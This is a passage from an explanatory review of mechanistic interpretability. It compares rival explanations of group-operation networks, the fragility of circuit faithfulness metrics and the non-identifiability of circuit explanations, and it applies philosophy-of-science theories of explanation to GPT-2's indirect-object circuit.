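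The network receives two rearrangements of five objects, $x$ and $y$, and must output the single rearrangement, $xy$, that combines them. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and performing one after another always gives one of the same 120, so they form what mathematicians call a group. The network has a single hidden layer of neurons and learns the task almost perfectly.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained it with representation theory, which assigns each rearrangement a matrix $\rho$ such that $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. In the simplest case the matrix is a single number, +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. On their account, the network works in three steps:

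1. Look up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Use the neurons to multiply them, which gives $\rho(xy)$.
3. Give each candidate answer $z$ a score of $\text{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1})$, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. This is largest when $z = xy$.

The evidence looked strong but was incomplete. In the main network, the scores predicted from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and using only those predictions reduced the loss by 70%. The same two representations accounted for nearly everything in the input weights. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched $\rho(xy)$ for the larger representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. However, $\rho(xy)$ made up only 11% of the variation in the neurons assigned to that representation, and how those neurons multiply matrices was not explained in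 detail.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and task and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of +1 and −1. They proposed that neurons track where particular objects go. Suppose $y$ moves object 5 to place $i$, and $x$ then moves whatever is in place $j$ to place 1. Object 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when $i = j$. In an idealised neuron, the two inputs contribute these amounts:

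| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of $x$, by $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution of $y$, by $i$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when $i = j$, so a neuron that fires indicates that object 5 is not in place 1. Each neuron misses the cases where the sum is negative, but a neuron with the signs reversed can cover those. With enough such neurons for different objects and places, the network identifies the answer by elimination. A set of rearrangements that all send the same object to the same place is an example of a coset, which gives the account its name.

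Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the sign of both inputs, which should preserve the zeros, and fell to 0% when they reversed only one, which should destroy them. When they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, so that each neuron also responded to negative sums, the loss fell. They argued that the representation account didn't predict this, and that most of the evidence for that account fitted cosets equally well. For example, the logits match the representation formula because counting the cosets that two rearrangements share gives similar numbers.

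Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. The main representation uses matrices with four rows and columns, and they act on a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each rearrangement's matrix shuffles the five vectors among themselves. The network has neurons for every pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$, and together they compute

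$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b'\; \text{ReLU}\!\left[a^\top (b - b')\right],$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector.

If the five vectors have length 1, the dot product of a vector with itself is 1 and that of two different vectors is −¼. For the right answer, $\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})$ leaves every vector in place. Pairs with $b = b'$ contribute nothing because their ReLU term is zero, and every other pair contributes +¼ times its ReLU term, the most it can. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some $b'$ onto a different vector $b$, and that pair contributes −1 times its ReLU term, which can only lower the score.

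This account explains both teams' findings. Wu and colleagues proved that if a neuron's input weights fit both earlier descriptions, they must also fit the new one. The earlier teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly without working out how the neurons combine. The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. The more common representation needs at least 25 neurons, and the rarer one needs at least 100.

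### What the proof settled

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn them into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 newly trained networks. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy. The proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. This proof builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly, checks it with a single run, and bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealised one.

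The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network because it doesn't specify many of the weights' values, and the proof assumed the worst about them. Wu and colleagues report that they couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone, but the comparison gives figures only for cosets.

Using their own account, they proved an average accuracy bound of 50.4%, but the bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and 0% for roughly half. They found that many of the networks with a 0% bound didn't fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and in others the vector $a$ varied from pair to pair. Among the 55% of networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%.

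The proofs therefore revealed a gap that the earlier evidence had not. All 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so a researcher who checked only those descriptions would have concluded that the networks all worked the same way. The interventions used to support the coset account couldn't reveal the gap either. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account couldn't be true, they got results in the same direction as before. Stander and colleagues had chosen tests that their account could have failed, but passing those tests didn't distinguish it from a similar account.

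As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a bound of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false, because the bound may be too loose. The stronger reason to prefer the new account is that it shows how the parts fit together, explains the earlier observations and supports a tight bound on many networks. For nearly half of the networks, though, nobody has shown that any of the three accounts is complete.

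### One circuit, many scores

Unlike in those two cases, the verdict on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small can change while the explanation stays the same. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the network's preference for the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores above 100% and below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the whole network does, and a score below 0% means it prefers the wrong one.

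| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Whole heads | Individual connections | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Average over other prompts | Value from one other prompt | Lower |
| Where to ablate parts of the circuit | Only at positions the circuit doesn't use | Not at all, but ablate everything else at every position | Lower |
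| Prompts used for the average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Order of calculation | Average first, then take the percentage | Take each prompt's percentage, then average | Much higher |

The original circuit specifies connections between heads at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions tests the claim most directly. This test gave a median well over 100%.

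The order of calculation matters because the denominator is tiny for some prompts. Suppose the network scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 1.65 out of 2.05, or 80%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. In the real data, a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands. The percentages also varied widely among ordinary prompts, so a circuit can average close to 100% while overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others.

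Some of the choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* illustrates this with a hard-coded transformer that computes the proportion of a given token. One connection carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that relied on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, which they treated as the truth. All three methods seemed to make mistakes, but they matched the resampling circuit perfectly.

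For the indirect-object task, zero ablation likewise tests how the model knows to produce a name at all, while mean ablation tests only how it picks the right one. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a more principled replacement value, the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. If a network returned $c^2$, with $c$ equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, mean ablation would replace $c$ with 5, but the constant with the lowest expected squared error would be about 5.9. Optimal ablation removes one arbitrary choice and measures how well the network could do without information from a part. Researchers must still choose whether to ablate heads or connections, and which prompts to use.

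### Telling the disagreements apart

A low score can reflect a disagreement about measurement, completeness or the algorithm, and each calls for a different response.

Measurement is the easiest to check, because the researcher can keep the explanation fixed while changing the baseline, the replacement value or the way of averaging. If the verdict changes, as it does for the indirect-object circuit, the researcher has to say which question the test was meant to answer before anyone can count the score for or against the explanation.

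If the verdict holds, the explanation may be incomplete, in which case adding the missing parts should raise the score without overturning the original claims. This is largely what happened with induction heads. How much to add depends on the explanation's purpose, which experiments can't determine.

When two explanations assign different computations to the same parts, scoring them separately may not help, since both can do well. Researchers need an experiment for which the two predict different results, ideally with a control network in which one explanation is known to be false. They should also consider that the two may both be parts of a fuller account. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues seemed to disagree about the algorithm, in large part because of what each had left out.

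## Can incompatible explanations all pass the tests?

Researchers can choose between two rival explanations by running an experiment for which they predict different results, but such an experiment must exist and someone must think of it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough of the available kind of data would determine its value. Likewise, an explanation of a network is identifiable if enough of the available kind of evidence would rule out every other explanation, apart from those with harmless differences such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. If an explanation isn't identifiable, collecting more of the same evidence won't rule out all its rivals. Automatic circuit searches are unstable partly because of small samples, and more data would reduce that part of the instability.

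*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two ways that identifiability can fail. In underspecification, there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, as with the earlier component that could have been counting commas or full stops. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. Different circuits, each containing only one of these pathways, can therefore reproduce the behaviour perfectly. The main remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The main remedy for overdetermination is to ask more probing questions, usually with new interventions.

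### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in a network small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

They first searched for circuits by deleting everything outside each candidate and keeping the 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in each circuit and counted the assignments consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had about 536 such assignments on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and looking for neurons that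 matched the intermediate steps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

A circuit with 24 interpretations, from another network trained on XOR, shows how the number of interpretations gets so large. One of its neurons is least active when the two bits differ, more active when both are 0 and most active when both are 1. If we count activations above 0.151 as "on", the neuron detects that the bits match, but with a cut-off of 0.397 it detects that both bits are 1. Each reading fits into a consistent account of the whole circuit.

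Some of the other differences are less serious. With the higher cut-off, the same neuron could be computing "not the first signal" or "neither signal" from its two input neurons. These gates disagree only when the first signal is off and the second is on, which is impossible because the original bits would have to be both 1 and both 0. Counting the two gates as rivals therefore inflates the total. But the search also left out gates spread over several neurons, which would have increased the total.

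Méloux and colleagues also tested whether changes to the network or its training would reduce the number of explanations.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Widening the hidden layers from 2 to 5 neurons | The median rose from 38 to 910,000 explanations when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms |
| Training on several gates at once | Fewer explanations, but no clear further drop beyond four gates |
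| Adding noise to the training inputs | Circuits fell from 52 to 29 on average, but interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400 |
| Training to a much lower loss | Slightly fewer algorithms passed, but each fitted in as many places |

In their experiments on width, Méloux and colleagues found no network with exactly one interpretation when they started from circuits, and fewer than 2% with exactly one placement when they started from algorithms. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not reduce the candidates to one either. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

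They trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't enumerate all of its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

These results prove that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't show how common the problem is in language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so an explanation has few answers to get right. Fewer explanations passed when a network learned several gates, which suggests that richer tasks rule out more of them. Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for a copying task. Stronger evidence of incompatible explanations is that two algorithms with different intermediate steps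 both got perfect scores in the same network.

### When the map does the work

An interchange intervention requires a map between the network and the algorithm. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers apply a reversible transformation to a layer's activations, replace some of the transformed coordinates with those from another input, and then reverse the transformation. The transformation is usually a rotation, which they train to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's.

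*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the transformation can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations, that every answer is reachable from some activations at each layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

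Suppose a network computes XOR, and we want to match it to an algorithm that records the first bit and then compares it with the second. If a layer's activations differ for every input, we can map them to two coordinates that each identify the whole input. The input 01 gives (01, 01), and the input 10 gives (10, 10). We treat the first coordinate as the record of the first bit and copy it from the run on 10 into the run on 01, which gives (10, 01). The algorithm now has a first bit of 1 from the run on 10 and a second bit of 1 from the run on 01, so it returns 0.

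Only the next step needs flexibility. The network never produces (10, 01) on an ordinary run, so its ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which activations this mixture should stand for. A fully flexible map can send it to any unused activations that make the network answer 0, and can treat every other mixture the same way. Every swap then gives the predicted answer, even if the network never records the first bit separately, because the map itself supplies the algorithm. A rotation can't do this, because what it does to enough ordinary activations determines what it does to every mixture.

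Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps can also be learned in practice. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm recorded the order in which the names appeared and used it to choose the answer. With a reversible neural network as the map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% for models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because those models can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's own performance.

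The flexible maps did fail one check. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

Allowing only linear maps would avoid the theorem, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss a mechanism that uses it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a similar problem in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if some map links its states to those of the computation, but a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues argue that these issues are best explored in connection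 with generalisation and prediction, which fits the flexible maps' failure on new names.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. They then consider a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb.

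Suppose, for example, that the added neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. In a sentence about a man, we replace the value along the halfway direction with the value from a sentence about a woman. This raises both coordinates by 3, so the verb coordinate goes from −1 to 2 and the model writes "are". The intervention makes it look as if gender controls the verb, although the model never uses the added neuron.

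In this example, the model's ordinary output would expose the mistake, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. But *Parasite Features* also reports such spurious features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

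*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, we may still not know where the network represents each variable. A stricter form of causal abstraction requires each variable to have a separate block of the network.

### Questions, allowed explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a common way to describe these problems. An interpretability task consists of a set of questions about the network, with weights for how much each one matters, a class of allowed explanations and a measure of error. The score of an explanation $e$ is its average error,

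$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\right],$$

where $q$ is a question drawn according to the weights and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed in advance to ignore. Familiar tests are special cases.

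| Test | Questions | Allowed explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output with everything else ablated? | Subsets of the network | Difference between outputs |
| Interchange accuracy | What is the output after this swap? | Maps between an algorithm and the network | Share of wrong predictions |

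In the result on flexible maps, the class of explanations is too large. For any swap, some allowed map gives the right answer, so more swaps of the same kind can't rule out the algorithm.

An example in the appendix shows the opposite problem, where the questions are too limited. A network receives a bit $X$, and two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it. The network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals $X$, and either component alone would be enough. The allowed explanations are four circuits: neither component, $A$ only, $B$ only, or both. A component left out of a circuit stays at 0, whatever anyone does to it in the network.

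| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | $A$ forced to 1 | $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Wrong if $X=1$ | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| $A$ only | Right | Right | Wrong if $X=0$ |
| $B$ only | Right | Wrong if $X=0$ | Right |
| Both | Right | Right | Right |

Three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest still leaves two circuits, $A$ only and $B$ only. Exchanging $A$ and $B$ doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats the two components alike can choose between them, including any measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the components' names.

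Interventions identify the correct circuit. If we force $A$ to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ still outputs $X$, so it is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. Only the circuit with both components remains, so preferring smaller explanations would have led to the wrong answer.

Asking fewer questions can't make the answer unique if at least one allowed explanation is exactly right. An explanation that answers every question correctly will also do so on a shorter list, so dropping questions never rules out a perfect explanation and may let in new ones. If every allowed explanation makes some errors, dropping questions might break a tie, but the winner would then depend on which questions the researcher chose to drop.

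In the example, we knew which interventions would distinguish the circuits. In a large network, a redundant pathway may work only in certain contexts, and finding an intervention that reveals it is an open problem.

### Comparing classes of explanations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) asks whether two models work in the same way without first asking how either one works. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

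Nobody can list every implementation, so they generate some. Starting from a model and its circuit, they alter components outside the circuit, which should change the network but not its interpretation. They then check whether the original's internal activations are more similar to those of its altered version or to those of the second model, and repeat the comparison with the roles reversed. If the two models share an interpretation, each outcome should be about equally common. If $f$ is the share of comparisons in which a model is closer to its own altered version, the score is

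$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2f - 1|.$$

The score is 1 when $f$ is one half, and 0 when a model is always closer to its own version.

They first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Each algorithm had 100 implementations, which scored high when compared with each other. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting algorithms scored 0.01 against counting algorithms, so the measure also picked up partial similarity.

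Sun and Toneva then turned to the indirect-object task, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and they could not explain why.

If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one that works the same way. But the method doesn't identify the shared algorithm, and it depends on starting with the right circuit. If the circuit leaves out a backup pathway, altering the components outside the circuit may change the mechanism that was supposed to stay the same.

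### Is non-uniqueness a defect?

A realist about mechanisms thinks that a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. If incompatible explanations pass the same tests, a realist concludes that the work is unfinished. A pragmatist judges explanations by whether they help people predict or control the network, and can accept several at once. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

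The comparison fits some ties better than others. No experiment can separate two theories that always make the same predictions, but "$A$ only" and "$B$ only" make different predictions when researchers force one of the components to 1. Researchers can intervene anywhere in a network, so they should look for such an experiment before deciding that a tie is permanent.

Pragmatists can't accept every explanation that passes a test either, because explanations that make the same predictions on the tested inputs may make different ones on new inputs. How useful an explanation is also depends on the purpose. The direction that mixes gender with the verb could help someone who wants to change the model's verbs, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether those verbs depend on gender.

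*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side, but argues that realists need identifiability even more. They can't claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence singles it out. The paper lets researchers choose any task, even one that favours their own explanation, as long as they report the choice. Once they fix the questions, the allowed explanations and the error measure, it is an objective matter which explanation does best.

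A pragmatist should therefore report what the explanation is for, which questions it must answer for that purpose, how large and how uncertain its errors are, and how it compares with a suitable null model. If several explanations do equally well, the pragmatist can use any of them but shouldn't present one as the only mechanism.

A realist also has to report which rival explanations were considered, which interventions would separate them, and the results of those interventions. If the analysis allowed only linear maps or a short list of algorithms, the realist needs a reason to think that the network's real mechanism is among them. When several rivals survive, the realist can claim only what they have in common. For the network with two copies of $X$, tested only on ordinary inputs, the realist could claim that at least one of $A$ and $B$ carries the bit to the output, but not that $A$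 does.

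## What does the philosophy of scientific explanation require of a good explanation?

An account of a network can predict its behaviour without explaining it, so both realists and pragmatists need a way to tell an explanation from an accurate summary. Philosophers of science have argued about this difference since the 1940s. Their theories are easiest to compare when applied to a single case, which here is GPT-2 small's completion of the sentence about Mary and John. On the usual account, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary".

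### Deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. They set four requirements:

1. The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include a general law, and the argument needs it.
3. Experiment or observation could test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

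If someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. The drop and the rise both follow from the laws of thermal expansion and some facts about the thermometer. Anyone who knew those laws and facts beforehand could have predicted the result, and Hempel and Oppenheim thought an explanation was fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction.

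By this standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. "The car turned over because a tyre burst at high speed" gives neither the laws nor enough of the conditions to predict the accident. When cotton prices crashed in 1946, newspapers reported that one large speculator had sold and smaller ones had followed in a panic. Hempel and Oppenheim made a similar complaint about this explanation, which relies on regularities about markets and human behaviour that nobody could state precisely.

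The best-known counterexample to the theory involves a flagpole. If the sun is 45° above the horizon and the pole's shadow is 10 metres long, the laws of optics and some geometry entail that the pole is 10 metres tall. The argument meets all four requirements, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. The theory also relies on the idea of a law, which is hard to define. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true, but only by coincidence, so it isn't a law. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon called the definition of a law one of the most vexing problems for the theory.

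On this theory, the story about the name movers is as incomplete as the one about the tyre. "These heads copy the name they attend to" is a rough generalisation about three heads in one network, and it doesn't entail that "Mary" will get the highest score. The full list of weights, together with the prompt and the rules of arithmetic, does entail it. That list gives a reader no insight, yet under the theory it fails to count as an explanation only because it lacks an empirical law.

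Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth requirement, that an explanation's premises be true, is more helpful. They argued that if premises only had to be well supported, an explanation would be correct until someone refuted it. Likewise, passing a test gives us a reason to believe a circuit explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation correct.

### Statistical relevance and causal structure

Wesley Salmon attacked the deductive theory with another counterexample. No man who takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and Mr Jones takes them, so it follows that he won't become pregnant. The pills are irrelevant, because he wouldn't have become pregnant anyway. In 1971 Salmon proposed that an explanation should instead list the factors that change the probability of the outcome. Within a population $A$, a factor $C$ is relevant to an outcome $B$ if

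$$P(B \mid A, C) \ne P(B \mid A).$$

Among men, taking the pills leaves the probability of pregnancy at zero, so the pills are not part of the explanation. The theory also handles some misleading correlations. A storm is more likely when the barometer falls, but once we know the air pressure, the barometer's reading doesn't change that probability. However, probabilities alone don't show the direction of causation. We would see the same pattern if the barometer controlled the pressure and the pressure controlled the storm.

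Salmon therefore turned to causes, and by 1984 he held that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the causal structure of the world. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, distinguish two aspects of his view. An etiological explanation cites an event's earlier causes, while a constitutive one describes the event's components. For a network, a history of its training would be etiological and a circuit would be constitutive.

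Salmon identified causal processes by their ability to carry a mark. A dent in a moving car travels with the car, whereas a distortion in its shadow disappears as soon as the shadow moves on. But a process can carry marks that are irrelevant to an explanation. If a billiard cue leaves chalk on the white ball, and the white ball passes some of it to another ball, the chalk follows the causal route but doesn't help explain why the second ball moved.

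In GPT-2 small, the correlation between a name mover's attention to "Mary" and the score for "Mary" is an example of statistical relevance. Path patching comes closer to Salmon's later theory because it traces a change along a chosen route. This is good evidence for the route, but information unrelated to names may also travel along it. Machamer, Darden and Craver add that describing how such changes, or "marks", are transmitted leaves out the kind of activity involved, which in this case is the name movers' copying.

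### Unification

Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that explaining means deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws explain falling apples, tides and planetary orbits because the same pattern works for all of them. On Kitcher's theory, a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height, even though we can derive the height from the shadow. We can already derive the heights of objects from facts about how they were made, whether or not they cast a shadow, so deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern without covering anything new.

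This answer doesn't work for every such case. Newton's laws let us calculate Mars's position last year from its position today, using the same pattern as a forecast. The backward calculation is just as unified as the forecast, but Mars's position today doesn't explain where it was last year.

A circuit for one type of sentence unifies very little. The induction heads are its best part by this standard, because similar heads also help explain how models continue repeated text and learn from examples in a prompt. Unification also counts in favour of the later account of group operations, which explained the findings of two teams that had seemed to disagree.

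### Interventions

James Woodward's 2003 theory ties explanation to control. A factor helps explain an outcome if changing that factor would change the outcome while everything that affects the outcome by another route stays the same. A rooster's crowing predicts the dawn but doesn't explain it, because making the rooster crow wouldn't make the sun rise. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) adopts Woodward's idea that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The more such questions an explanation answers, the deeper it is.

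Craver's counterexample is Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from water into glass. The law meets Woodward's condition because we can change the angle of the incoming beam and use the law to predict the result. But someone can know the law without knowing why light bends.

The circuit does well by this standard. When Wang and colleagues reversed the signal for the position of the repeated name, the network scored the wrong name above the right one. But the formula they fitted to these experiments, like Snell's law, describes an effect without explaining its mechanism. It gives the size of the change but doesn't show how earlier heads produce the position signal.

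### Mechanisms

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, argue that an explanation should identify the parts of a mechanism and what they do. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end. For instance, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. If we draw the stages as A → B → C, we have to say which activity each arrow stands for. A description is only a mechanism sketch if nobody can yet say what some of its arrows stand for.

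The indirect-object account is a sketch in this sense, although a detailed one. Attending and copying are definite activities, but the account doesn't explain how the induction heads lead to the position signal, and it leaves out the MLPs.

Craver warns that words such as "encode", "process", "represent" and "inhibit" can hide such gaps. He calls them filler terms when they stand for a process that nobody has identified. "S-inhibition head" is a filler term until someone adds that these heads change the name movers' queries, and so where the name movers attend. "Induction head" and "feature for planning" also need an account of the process they stand for.

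Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that mechanists haven't given rules strict enough to separate correct explanations from bad ones. Mechanists require causal relations, the proper parts and the right level of detail, but don't adequately say which parts are proper or which level is right. Interpretability researchers have the same difficulty when they choose between heads, features and pieces of the weights. Weiskopf, in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, argues that some models of how people recognise and categorise objects meet the standards for explanation even though they aren't mechanistic. If he is right, an algorithm might explain a network's answers even if nobody could assign its steps to particular components, though it would not support claims about what those components do.

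### How it might work and how it does

Craver distinguishes a how-possibly model, which shows how something could produce a result, from a how-actually model, which describes the parts and activities that do produce it. In his example, a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths on two logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. How-plausibly models fall between the two and fit what scientists already know about the parts.

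His main case is the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced the pulse in the giant nerve fibre of a squid and could be applied to many other cells. The equations described how easily charged particles crossed the membrane at each moment, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained why the membrane's permeability changed. The "activation particles" they had pictured moving in the membrane were fictions. Biologists later found that the membrane has channels that open and close, which changes how easily the charged particles cross.

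Craver lists five signs that a proposed part is real: it has a stable set of properties, several independent methods detect it, experimenters can use it to change other things, it exists under the conditions in question, and it is relevant to the behaviour. Features from sparse autoencoders don't always show these signs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained autoencoders can find different features in the same model, even when the larger subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. In such cases, the subspaces are better candidates for real parts than the individual features.

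An attribution graph likewise starts as a how-possibly model, because it describes a replacement for the network. Interventions on the original network, such as those in the rhyming study, can move it towards a how-actually model. The highly flexible maps that matched an algorithm to random networks remained how-possibly models despite their perfect scores. Craver advises testing a model under abnormal conditions and looking at side effects, since two models that agree about normal behaviour may disagree about both. The flexible maps' failure on new names is evidence of this kind.

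### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

A working brain contains blood vessels and cell nuclei that may have no role in a particular behaviour. In 2007 Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for deciding which parts belong in an explanation. A part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole and changing that behaviour also changes the part. In GPT-2 small, a researcher would patch a name mover and see whether the answer changes, then make the network do the task and check that the name mover becomes active.

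Michael Baumgartner and other critics replied that the second half of the test is incoherent if it requires an ideal intervention in Woodward's sense. Such an intervention on the whole would have to affect the part only through the whole. But the whole consists of its parts, so nobody can change its behaviour without directly changing some of them.

Craver and colleagues answered in 2021 by treating the behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output. A part belongs if it lies causally between the two, and they consider the following results jointly sufficient to establish this:

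- Blocking the part while supplying the usual input changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- Supplying the usual input, and getting the usual output, also activates the part.
- The activity in the blocking and stimulating experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity in the normal process.

The last condition matters for interpretability because an experimenter who pushes a feature far beyond its normal range may get the expected output without learning what the feature normally does.

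In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue that the new test abandons the original aim, because finding what lies between an input and an output is ordinary causal discovery and does not identify a special relation between parts and wholes. They also find "causally between" unclear. Their final objection is that the test gives sufficient conditions but no necessary ones, so it never shows that a part does not belong to a mechanism. For example, removing one of a person's kidneys has no effect on the concentration of the blood because the other compensates, but both kidneys are parts of the mechanism that regulates it.

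For a neural network, the first of these objections matters little, since researchers already define a behaviour by its inputs and outputs and are content with causal explanations. The lack of a test for exclusion matters more, because the name movers and their backups resemble the two kidneys, so a null result from ablating one head can't justify leaving it out. Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory on which a behaviour and its parts are linked because no experiment can separate them. That theory would allow exclusions, but applying it would mean searching for any intervention that separates the two, and a failed search might have missed one.

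### The best explanation and the feeling of understanding

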